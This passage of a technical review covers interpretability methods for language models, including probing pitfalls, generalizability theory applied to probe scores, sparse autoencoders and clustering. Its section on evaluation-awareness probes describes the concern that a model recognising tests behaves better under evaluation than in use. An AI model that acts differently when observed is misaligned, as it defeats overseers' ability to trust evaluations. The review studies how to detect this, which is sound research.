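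Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the same scores on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. Because a probe's boundary may differ from the model's own, they change the activation in whatever direction raises the score of "run" relative to "runs". Their method was more reliable than earlier ones, but it is less suitable for showing that the model uses what the probe reads. A direction chosen to change the verb will tend to change it whether or not the model normally gets the subject's number from that direction.

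Selectivity matters when testing behaviour as well as when testing probes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed activation directions that separate text from images while models solved purely verbal problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation problems and rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions. Removing random directions that carried a similar amount of the activations' energy did not produce this kind of gap.

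Two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but none of the directions or subspaces tested there selectively affected performance on spatial problems. The main direction overlapped with large components of the activations, so removing it damaged performance broadly. If Zhang and colleagues had measured only the spatial problems, they could have mistaken this general damage for evidence that the models use that direction to solve them.

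### Checks before writing "the model uses"

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a model uses the subject's number at layer 15 to choose the verb. The minimum is:

1. Balance the probe's training data, so that the subject's number does not go along with the number of the nearest noun or the topic.

2. Fit the probe and intervene on the same vector. For Pythia models, a common software setting returns the last layer's activation after a final normalisation, while an intervention on the layer's output acts before it.

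3. After a removal, fit a new probe to the changed activations. If it recovers the label, the removal says nothing about whether the model needs it. A stronger nonlinear probe should also fail before the researcher says that the information is gone.

4. Compare the effect with several random removals of the same number of directions, matched for variance where possible.

5. Measure something that should stay the same, such as the number of the other noun and the model's accuracy on unrelated questions.

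6. Replace singular with plural and check that the verb changes accordingly. Removal alone can produce errors for many reasons, while a correct switch is much harder to get by accident.

7. If nothing changes, check whether the intervention survives into later layers and whether the model rebuilds the label there.

Even if the results agree, the claim should name the layer, the intervention and the kind of text. Another researcher can test a claim such as "Replacing the subject's linearly decodable grammatical number at layer 15 changes the verb in these sentences."

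## Comparing probe scores across layers, prompts and models

Researchers often use probe scores to rank models, or to ask whether a property gets stronger as models grow. A score that is sound for one model and one set of prompts can still be useless for these comparisons, because other prompts might raise one model's score and lower another's. The clearest example is evaluation awareness, the label for whether a model takes its prompt for a test. People want to detect it because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

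*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the probe score rises with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared 11 models and found no such rise. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best AUROC was 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.792 at 3 billion and 0.690 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion.

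Both studies computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer from about 200 contrasting prompts, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" with yes and no as the possible answers. They then scored 400 other prompts, half tests and half ordinary requests, and reported the layer with the best result.

### One method, 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much such results depend on the wording. Noël wrote six framings that tell the model it is being tested and six that tell it that it is in ordinary use, then tested all 36 pairs. The task text was identical throughout, so only the framing could make the resulting directions differ. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

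The table shows three of the 36 combinations on Qwen 2.5. All three use the same evaluation framing, which says that human supervisors are watching the session. Only the deployment framing changes:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
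| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that awareness grows with model size if they chose the agent framing, but that it shrinks if they chose the private chat. The negative correlation in the private chat depends almost entirely on the smallest model, since the other three scores are within 0.002 of each other.

Correlations based on four models are usually too noisy to interpret. To check for this noise, Noël split the 400 scoring prompts into random halves and computed each framing's slope on both. The slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set, so a framing's slope is mostly reproducible on other scoring prompts. This is not evidence that the slope is reliable for larger models, because both halves use the same four models.

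Over all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Two other model families, Qwen3 (six sizes) and OLMo-2 (four sizes), also produced both signs, though 67% and 83% of their correlations, respectively, were positive. Noël argues that the variation among the framings is realistic because both published correlations fall within their range. This argument is weak because the range covers nearly every possible correlation and would therefore contain almost any published value.

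The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had a similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68°. The gap was just as large at the last token alone (0.98 against 0.35), so averaging over many prompt tokens does not explain it. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings.

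### Why more test items do not help

Suppose model X scores 0.70 and model Y 0.60 with one prompt, but X scores 0.55 and Y 0.65 with another. Using ten times as many test items would make all four scores more precise, but the models' ranking would still depend on the prompt.

Generalizability theory, which psychologists introduced in the 1960s, measures how much this matters. It treats a score as a sum of parts:

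score = average + model + prompt + items + (model × prompt) + (model × items) + remainder

The "model" part is how far a model is above or below average over all prompts and items. The "model × prompt" part is how much more a particular prompt raises or lowers one model's score than other models' scores. The remainder includes every other combination. A prompt that raises every model's score by 0.1 does not affect the ranking, so only the parts that involve both the model and something else count as error. *Modeling unit non-response and validity of online teaching evaluation in higher education* applies the same rule to students' ratings of lecturers, where a question that draws low ratings adds error only if it lowers some lecturers' ratings more than others'.

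The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from real differences between models:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₚ and σ²ₘᵢ are the variances of the model × prompt and model × items interactions, and σ²ᵣ is the residual variance. The researcher averages over k prompts and n blocks of test items. A coefficient of 1 means a repeat with new prompts and items would rank the models the same way, and 0 means the ranking is arbitrary. A common target is 0.80.

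Take some invented variances: 4 between models, 12 for model × prompt, 1 for model × items and 3 for the remainder. With one prompt and one block of items, Eρ² = 4/(4 + 12 + 1 + 3) = 0.20. Larger samples give:

| Prompts (k) | Blocks of items (n) | Calculation | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 1 + 3) | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 0.01 + 0.03) | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1.2 + 1 + 0.3) | 0.62 |
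| 10 | 10 | 4 / (4 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.03) | 0.75 |

A hundred times as many items barely improve the coefficient, because the 12 is divided only by the number of prompts.

Across the four Qwen 2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the model × prompt variance was 13.4 times the model × item variance. With a single prompt, the coefficient was 0.018. Using unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, while using unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

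It is therefore hard to say how many prompts are enough. Noël suggests about nine, but this assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores do. Using OLMo-2's variances gives ten. A stricter calculation treats evaluation and deployment framings as separate sources of variation and requires 56 evaluation framings. This is more appropriate because combining six evaluation framings with six deployment framings does not produce 36 independent prompts. Treating the combinations as independent raised the coefficient for the whole experiment from 0.257 to 0.629.

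Published descriptions of the method left open other choices besides the prompts. Noël wrote 12 versions that fit these descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, and which line endings the prompt file uses. In an analysis that included these versions, the differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. During the project, a change in line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

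Whether this variation counts as error depends on the comparison. *Beyond classical metrics*, which explains the theory for physiological measurements, notes that reliability always depends on the conditions one wants to generalise to. For Noël's whole design, the coefficient was 0.526 if everyone used the same code and 0.041 if they might use any version. Two research groups can therefore each have consistent results that should not be compared directly.

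The 0.8% and 0.018 come from four small models of one family, and Noël designed the framings instead of sampling them from what researchers write, so neither number should be applied to other models. In Qwen3, the model's share was 3.2% and the coefficient 0.067, and in OLMo-2 they were 13.1% and 0.263. But the model × prompt variance exceeded the variance between models in all three families, and no family's coefficient came close to 0.80 with one prompt. The problem also affects measurements other than activations. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same science questions in 32 prompt formats, and the reliability of one format for measuring which questions are hard for a model ranged from 0.04 to 0.65.

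### Content-free directions

A direction that contains no information about the label will usually score above zero here, because the score takes the best of many layers and counts deviations on either side of 0.5. The fair baseline is therefore the score that such a direction gets from the same procedure.

Noël built such directions from the prompts that Manek released. Each question i gives two activations, aᵢ and bᵢ, one for each answer. The published direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The content-free direction is

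d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to a direction that nobody trained on the test items. It keeps the prompts, the averaging and the choice of layer, and destroys only the distinction between "yes, this is a test" and "no".

Across four Qwen models and two prompt formats, the content-free directions reached on average between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The 400 test prompts explain much of this result. The tests are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, while the ordinary prompts are real user requests, and a classifier using only word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993.

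It may still seem odd that an arbitrary direction picks up this difference. Let δ be the gap between the two classes' average activations, and Σ their within-class covariance. Along a random direction in D dimensions, the squared gap is |δ|²/D on average and the variance is tr(Σ)/D, where tr(Σ) adds up the variances of all the coordinates. The D cancels, which leaves

d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ).

If this ratio is 0.06, then d′ ≈ 0.25 and the AUROC is Φ(0.25/√2) ≈ 0.57. Noël's estimate from the measured activations was also 0.570, and the observed average at a single layer was 0.599. The best AUROC among about 30 layers will be higher than that average.

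Noël counted a published score as real signal if it was at least two standard deviations above the content-free average. One of the four models passed with one format, and two others passed with the other format. Manek's released code includes both formats but no record of which one produced the published scores. For the smallest model, the published score is 0.211, and the content-free average is 0.148 in one format and 0.206 in the other.

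These results show that this set of test prompts can hardly distinguish recognition of a test from a response to format. Models may still recognise tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its probes stopped generalising when the researchers rewrote one kind of prompt in the format of the other.

### What remains of the two studies

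Chaudhary and colleagues found that probe scores rise with model size, and this trend remains after the one correction Noël could apply, which subtracts the amount gained by choosing the best of many layers. That amount is about 30% of the reported score in the median model, but it hardly changes with size, so subtracting it lowers the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could not run the content-free control, which requires new activations from models of up to 70 billion parameters, and nobody has replicated the trend with other framings.

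The original study also left the Qwen models out of its main analysis because their scores followed a different pattern and earlier work suggested that they had seen some benchmarks in training. With Noël's framings, the small Qwen 2.5 models outscored the large ones in 18 of 36 combinations. Contamination is a property of the model and should show up with any framing, so high scores for small models with one set of prompts are not enough to diagnose it.

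Manek's main claim was that the depth of the best layer changes with model size. The best layer was near the end of Qwen's 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, but in the first few layers at 14 and 32 billion. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the worst case. The curve of AUROC by layer is nearly flat at the top, so small changes determine which layer scores highest. The best depth may well shift with model size, but the location of the maximum is too unstable to establish this.

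Noël attributes the disagreement about the trend to the choice of prompts, but this is doubtful because the two studies probably used the same set. Both describe a synthetic set of 203 contrasting prompts and follow the same earlier method. Their main analyses had no models in common, and neither study found a steady rise in Qwen 2.5, the one family that both tested. Differences in formatting or code could also have contributed. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the chat template substantially changed the score of GPT-OSS-20B. The results from the 36 framings do establish that neither study could have settled the question with one set of prompts.

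### The best of many layers

Layer selection inflates scores in ordinary probing too. Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured the effect with 45 pairs of true and false statements and 29 candidate layers, by randomly swapping the "true" and "false" labels within pairs and repeating the whole search. The best AUROC averaged 0.588 across these searches and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of them. The real direction scored far higher, at 0.938, but layer selection alone could have produced a score of 0.65. In Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues' *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), random directions with the same freedom of selection scored between 0.530 and 0.714 on seven benchmarks, so no single correction fits every dataset.

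A low score can also mislead, because it can look like a strong inverted signal even when random directions score as low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports probes with AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.22 at two layers, both within the range that 2,000 random directions produced.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, compared choosing the layer on validation data with choosing it on the test set. Choosing it on validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also eliminated a middle layer's apparent advantage over the output.

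With little data, a researcher can use nested cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data, chooses a layer using only the training portion, and scores that layer on the rest. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this for 50 splits and chose layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The choice varied so much between splits that "correctness peaks at layer 30" would have been too precise a claim.

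### Ties at the ceiling and intervals over seeds

Probe scores close to the maximum can't be used to rank layers, prompts or models. Kumar's deception probes reached at least 0.998 on all four sizes of Gemma 3, and the layers were effectively tied. The highest-scoring layers were at 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% of the depth, and for the 4-billion-parameter model the 95% interval for the peak's location ran from 3% to 94%.

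When probe accuracies are too close to distinguish models, a harder test set can help, but *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead adds random noise to the activations until the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. Three fine-tuned copies of a model had peak accuracies between 0.740 and 0.750. The copy trained on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated an average noise level of 5.63, while the two trained on natural text tolerated 6.94 and 7.38. Comparisons between layers also require rescaling, because activations were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbed them less. Rescaling reduced the late layers' advantage in noise tolerance from 7–15 times to about 2 times.

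The random seed can change the result of a comparison between models. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a syntax probe on one Gemma model scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 with three seeds, while the probe on a Llama model scored 0.625 every time. A single run could therefore have put the Gemma model level with the Llama model or well below it.

An interval covers only the choices that the researcher varied. Kramár and colleagues keep the best of 100 seeds for their Gemini probes, so their intervals estimate how the result would change with another 100 seeds but leave out the uncertainty from a limited test set. A difference-of-means direction doesn't depend on a seed, and resampling test items can give it a narrow interval even if another prompt would reverse the ranking.

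### What a fair comparison reports

A company that wants to claim its new model recognises tests more reliably than the old one should write several evaluation framings and several deployment framings, then publish both models' scores for every pairing of the two. An average alone would hide any pairs on which the old model scores higher. About ten framings of each kind would be a reasonable start, and the company can then estimate the variances to decide whether it needs more.

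The company should report each score alongside the average and spread of scores from content-free directions that went through the same search over layers, and the score of a text-only classifier on the same test prompts. It should choose the layer on separate data and report how often each layer scores highest when it resamples that data. If probe scores are near 1 for both models, the company needs harder test prompts to rank them.

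The exact prompt format, the tokens averaged and the layers searched also belong in the report, and releasing the code and activations is the surest way to include them. Noël could reanalyse the two earlier studies only because both groups had released such files. Even then, two of the score files had the layer and test-item axes swapped relative to the rest, and the sign of a published trend depended on which arrangement was intended.

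## Finding structure first and naming it afterwards

Probing starts from a label that a researcher chose, so it can only find properties that someone thought to look for. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, collecting activations without labels, sorting or decomposing them, and then trying to name each pattern. This can reveal distinctions that no annotation scheme contains. But people can find some description for almost any group of words, so the name needs as much checking as a probe does.

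### Clusters of tokens

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran news sentences through BERT and grouped each layer's activations for about 210,000 tokens into 1,000 clusters, which they call latent concepts. They left out function words and any word that occurred only once or more than ten times.

The sorting starts with every token in its own cluster and keeps merging two clusters until 1,000 are left. At each step it chooses the merger that adds least to the squared distances between activations and their cluster's average. For clusters A and B with averages μ_A and μ_B, the increase is

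[|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|)] ‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional activations 0, 1 and 5. Merging the first two adds ½ × 1² = 0.5 to the within-cluster sum of squares, and merging the last two adds ½ × 4² = 8, so the first two merge. Because activations depend on context, occurrences of the same word can end up in different clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) shows this for "trump", whose different senses and uses fall into separate clusters.

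A cluster matches a human category if at least 90% of its tokens carry that label. If an automatic tagger labels 186 of a cluster's 200 tokens as cardinal numbers, the share is 93% and the cluster matches. With 170 cardinal numbers, the share would be 85% and the cluster would count as unmatched, even though the label fits most of its tokens. A matching cluster may also contain only a small part of the category. If the data contain 6,000 cardinal numbers, the 186 in the matching cluster are about 3% of them.

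In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) print a formula that divides by the size of the human category instead, which would give the 3%. Hardly any cluster could reach 90% under that formula, so their high match rates suggest that they also divided by the size of the cluster.

In BERT's last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech and 229 matched a pattern of capitalisation. No other kind of category matched more than 10% of the clusters. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, about half of the clusters matched one of those classes.

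Most of the remaining clusters were meaningful. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 meaningful. Of the 174 labels they wrote, 152 described what the words meant, such as places in Germany. BERT had separated decimal numbers that were percentages from those that were sums of money, though a part-of-speech tagger labels both as cardinal numbers. Another cluster grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "Maid" and "Nanny", and included "housekeeping" from a headline praising welfare staff for good financial housekeeping. A researcher probing for gender bias would have had to suspect that word before testing it.

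People find patterns easily, though. The annotators' agreement on what was meaningful was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they had also seen clusters from an untrained copy of BERT, their judgments would have indicated how much of the 87% came from training.

### What the match rates mean

Sajjad and colleagues repeated the matching on seven models and averaged over layers. The share of clusters that matched some human category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R. In many of XLM-R's clusters, the tokens share only a string of letters, so its high match rate doesn't show that it encodes the most about language. Its tokenizer serves many languages and cuts words into small pieces, and tokens with the same pieces end up in the same cluster. As many as 48% of clusters matched on a letter sequence alone.

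Clusters matched parts of speech most often in the higher layers, around 8 to 10 of 12, whereas edge probing placed part of speech near the bottom of BERT. These findings are compatible because a probe can use a small component of the activation and ignore the rest, while clustering groups activations by whatever varies most. In the lower layers, that is probably the identity of the word. A probe can therefore decode part of speech at a layer whose clusters don't match it.

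Many unmatched clusters mixed categories, for example countries with the adjectives derived from them. Sajjad and colleagues could account for most of these with a combination of three categories, though three categories will cover a cluster more easily than one. The labels came from taggers built on BERT, so some matches may reflect the taggers' errors. *ConceptX* (2022), a platform built around the same method, attaches automatic labels where they fit and has people annotate the clusters.

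Clustering also helps compare a model before and after further training. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three models, including BERT, on tasks such as sentiment classification. They used 600 clusters per layer and a stricter threshold of 95%. After training on sentiment, the share of BERT's clusters that matched a part of speech fell from 17.6% to 11.2% across all layers, and to below 5% in the final layers. When they instead trained BERT to tag parts of speech, more than 80% of the clusters in the final layers matched a part of speech.

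After fine-tuning, the final layers of the sentiment models contained positive and negative clusters, in which at least 95% of the words came from sentences with the same label. They contained no such clusters before fine-tuning. Durrani and colleagues then put single words from these clusters in front of other sentences. For BERT, words from the five most effective clusters of each kind changed the predicted sentiment 41% to 45% of the time. One hate-speech classifier labeled up to 91.5% of harmless sentences as toxic when words from toxic clusters were added, but words from non-toxic clusters never made it label a toxic sentence as harmless. This suggests that the classifiers depend heavily on individual words, although the experiment would need words from neutral clusters to show how many predictions change when any word is added. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, no clusters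 aligned with the answers.

Merging clusters this way requires a distance for every pair of tokens, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning a codebook, a list of vectors that represent the concepts. The method needs about as much computation as k-means, a fast clustering method. Its clearest gains were on decoder-only models, the type used in current chatbots.

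### Sparse autoencoders

A token belongs to one cluster only, but "Paris" in a complaint about a hotel is at once a city, a proper noun and part of a complaint. A sparse autoencoder can record all of these, because it rewrites each activation as a sum of features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the usual form, which in this notation is

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

The list f says how strongly each feature is active, and each column of W_d is that feature's direction. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most of f at zero. The simplest way is to minimise

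‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where λ sets the price of using features. The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues study turns the 3,584 coordinates of an activation in Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 features, and typically fewer than 1% of such features are active on any input.

The penalty on feature strengths affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose an activation is (3, 3), where the first coordinate stands for "French" and the second for "city". An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both features at strength 3, for a penalty of 6λ. If it also has the direction (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can represent the activation at strength 4.24, for a penalty of 4.24λ. The autoencoder will then tend to use a "French city" feature for Paris and leave "French" inactive. Someone using the "French" feature to detect French things would then miss French cities.

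In the Gemma autoencoder, one feature is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature looks sensible by itself, and you can see that the first one misses "state" only by comparing the two.

### Names written by a language model

Reading through examples for 16,384 features by hand is impractical, so researchers have a language model name each feature by describing what the passages that activate it have in common. For "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" the description should be mathematics, and for "freind" and "recieve" it should be misspellings. A scoring model then uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature, where random guessing would score 0.5. Other scores measure whether the description identifies the right tokens, or how similar it is to the passages.

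A feature's name can be badly wrong even when the feature separates a category accurately. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated Italy from other countries with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

DECODE is a visual tool for finding such failures and working out whether the name or the feature is at fault. It collects descriptions from three language models, computes three scores for each and measures how far the descriptions agree. The user goes through three stages:

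1. Compare pairs of features with similar directions, and set aside those that split one concept arbitrarily, such as "sta" and "state".
2. Read passages that activate a feature, decide what they share, and check whether the descriptions mention it.
3. If they don't, decide whether the descriptions missed a surface pattern such as a prefix, missed a context such as a topic, or had nothing to describe because the feature responds to unrelated passages.

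A classifier learns from these decisions and labels the remaining features. Three specialists each spent about two hours on all 16,384 features and labelled between 85 and 106 of them fully by hand. In their final results, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the failures (84% to 89%, depending on the specialist) were features without a coherent pattern, which better naming cannot fix.

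Kim and colleagues compared these labels with a reference set of 233 features, labelled by one of the researchers with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and then averages across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Labelling by the automatic scores alone reached 0.36, while the specialists reached 0.37 to 0.41 individually and 0.62 together. Using only the automatic scores identified just 10% of the incoherent features and classed 58% of them as well explained. The specialists identified 67% to 87% of the incoherent features.

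The combined result of 0.62 tests only hand labelling, because the reference set consists of the features that at least one specialist had labelled by hand. On features where a specialist relied on the classifier, macro-F1 was only 0.23 to 0.29. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the classifier may do better elsewhere, but it produced nearly all of the 16,384 labels. The overall proportions are more believable than any one feature's label, because the three specialists arrived at similar proportions.

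### Probes on sparse features

If sparse features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and learn fewer shortcuts than one that uses thousands of raw coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, from grammaticality to whether a headline made the front page. For each task they chose the k features with the largest gap

|average strength among positives − average strength among negatives|

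and fitted a logistic regression on those, with k = 16 or 128. The competition was logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods.

The autoencoders came in several sizes and settings, and with enough attempts one of them will beat the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best validation score for each task, and compared test scores with and without sparse probes among the options. On Gemma-2-9B with plenty of data, they selected a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including sparse probes lowered the average test score slightly. Sparse probes gave no meaningful average improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When some training labels were deliberately wrong, a sparse probe had no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

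They also generalised worse to changed data in most of the eight tests. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its description mentions living rooms but does not indicate this failure. Dropping features that a language model judged irrelevant raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the changed data had lowered it, and reduced performance on a third.

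Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse probes that take each feature's maximum over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 tasks and found that they won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines included attention probes, which can also use the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

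Sparse features helped to find faults in datasets. In CoLA, a grammaticality test, a feature for ungrammatical text was often active on sentences labelled as correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the test's sentences, their vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a feature for punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression led to the same discoveries when the researchers looked at the examples it scored highest. But on the CoLA sentences with disputed labels, the sparse feature agreed with the language models' vote considerably more often than logistic regression did.

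Newer autoencoders have not clearly changed this conclusion. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes how the encoder measures the match between an activation and a feature, and raises the score of single-feature probes on eight datasets from 0.667 to about 0.81. This gain is large, but it is measured only against another autoencoder. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains on a standard benchmark for autoencoders, but only marginal gains on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

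The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies used different features, pooling, classifiers and baselines. One positive study, for example, compared its sparse probes with raw activations from the last token only. The survey's point is fair, but it gives a practitioner with labels no reason to start with an autoencoder, since logistic regression and an attention probe need less compute and are usually at least as good.

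### From a concept to the prediction

A well-named cluster or feature may still have no effect on the output. Interpreto, a software library that Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTERPRETO*, estimates the effect with derivatives. It splits the model at a chosen layer, learns concepts from the activations there (with a sparse autoencoder or one of several older methods), names them, and calculates how much the output would change if each concept became slightly stronger. If y is the score of the predicted class and cᵢ the strength of concept i, the two available measures are

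gradient: ∂y/∂cᵢ

concept × gradient: cᵢ · ∂y/∂cᵢ.

Suppose an emotion classifier predicts "fear" for a message. The concept "danger" has strength 4 and gradient 0.1, and the concept "darkness" has strength 0.5 and gradient 0.6. The gradient ranks darkness first, because a small increase in darkness would raise the fear score more than the same increase in danger. Concept × gradient gives 0.4 for danger and 0.3 for darkness, so danger contributes more to this message's fear score.

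Both measures describe the effects of small changes, and large changes can have different effects. Suppose y = min(c₁ + c₂, 1) and both concepts have strength 1. Slightly raising or lowering either concept leaves y at 1, so both get an importance of 0, yet removing both would reduce y to 0. The derivatives are a quick way to choose which of many concepts to test. Testing a concept means removing or replacing it, with the controls that apply to any intervention.

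Derivatives can also link an activation directly to output words. The logit lens, an older method, takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into word scores as if it were the last one, which ignores everything the remaining layers would do. The Jacobian lens approximates those layers by a matrix J, which contains the derivatives of the final activation with respect to h:

word scores ≈ W_U J h,

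where W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. Suppose that the first coordinate of the final activation favours "dog" and the second "cat", and that h = (2, 1). The logit lens gives "dog". If the later layers move everything from the first coordinate into the second, then Jh = (0, 3) and the Jacobian lens gives "cat", as the model would.

Barez and colleagues describe this as decoding the model's "computational dispositions". The result is a list of words that the activation makes more likely, so nobody has to supply labels. The method works best for content that a single word can express. Because it relies on derivatives, it is less reliable when later layers respond nonlinearly.

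### Readers that answer in words

A more ambitious approach is to give the activation to a language model and ask about it in plain English. Patchscopes does this without any training. The researcher takes an activation from one text and substitutes it for the activation at a chosen token in a second prompt. The second prompt might repeat a few words ("cat" and "cat", "hello" and "hello") and end with a placeholder, so that the model continues with whatever word the inserted activation represents. It might instead ask for a description.

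LatentQA trains the reader on examples that each contain activations, a question about them and the correct answer. If the activations come from a prompt that tells a model to talk like a pirate, the question might be how the assistant will speak. The reader is usually a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to give the right answers. Activation oracles extend this training to a wider mix of tasks, such as answering yes/no questions about a text or recovering the words near the activation, in the hope that the reader will answer questions unlike those it was trained on.

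The main doubt is whether the answer comes from the model under study or from the reader. Suppose a customer writes that her flight was cancelled and she missed a funeral, and a researcher asks the reader whether the model represents her as upset. The activations contain much information about her words. A reader that recovers "missed a funeral" can infer that she is upset and answer yes, even if the model has no representation of her mood. Decoding from the retina raises the same problem, but it is worse here because the reader is a language model that has itself learned how people react to such events. Training may also encourage this kind of inference if the prompt alone determines every training answer, because the reader can then do well by reconstructing the prompt.

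The simplest control is to give another language model the text without the activations and ask it the same questions. If that model answers as well as the reader, the reader's answers are not evidence of anything beyond the input. This is the same text-only baseline with a much stronger classifier.

A better test uses questions that cannot be answered from the text alone. For example, two models might read the same question about the capital of Australia, where one will answer Canberra and the other Sydney. The reader should predict different answers from their activations. If it predicts Canberra for both, it may be drawing on its own knowledge. Another test is to insert activations from an unrelated text. If the reader's answer stays the same, it must come from the wording of the question put to the reader.

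A reader can return a fluent explanation of a property that isn't there, whereas a probe returns a number for a label that somebody defined. The reader's answers are useful as suggestions, which a researcher can test by turning them into labels and collecting examples.

### When to start from labels and when from structure

Labels are the better starting point for someone who knows which property to look for and has examples of it. The baselines in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison are quick to fit, and their errors are easy to measure. Starting from structure makes sense when nobody knows what to look for, such as when fine-tuning has changed a model in unknown ways or a dataset may contain a shortcut. Clusters are suited to finding what dominates a layer, while sparse features work well for texts with several properties at once.

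Searching through so many patterns makes chance matches likely. Suppose a developer has five examples of a fault and five normal ones. A feature with random values has a 1/252 chance of being higher on all five faults than on any normal example, because there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten rank highest. Among 16,384 independent random features, about 65 would separate the two groups this way. The number is lower for real sparse features, which are mostly zero, but perfectly separating ten examples is still weak evidence that a feature tracks the fault.

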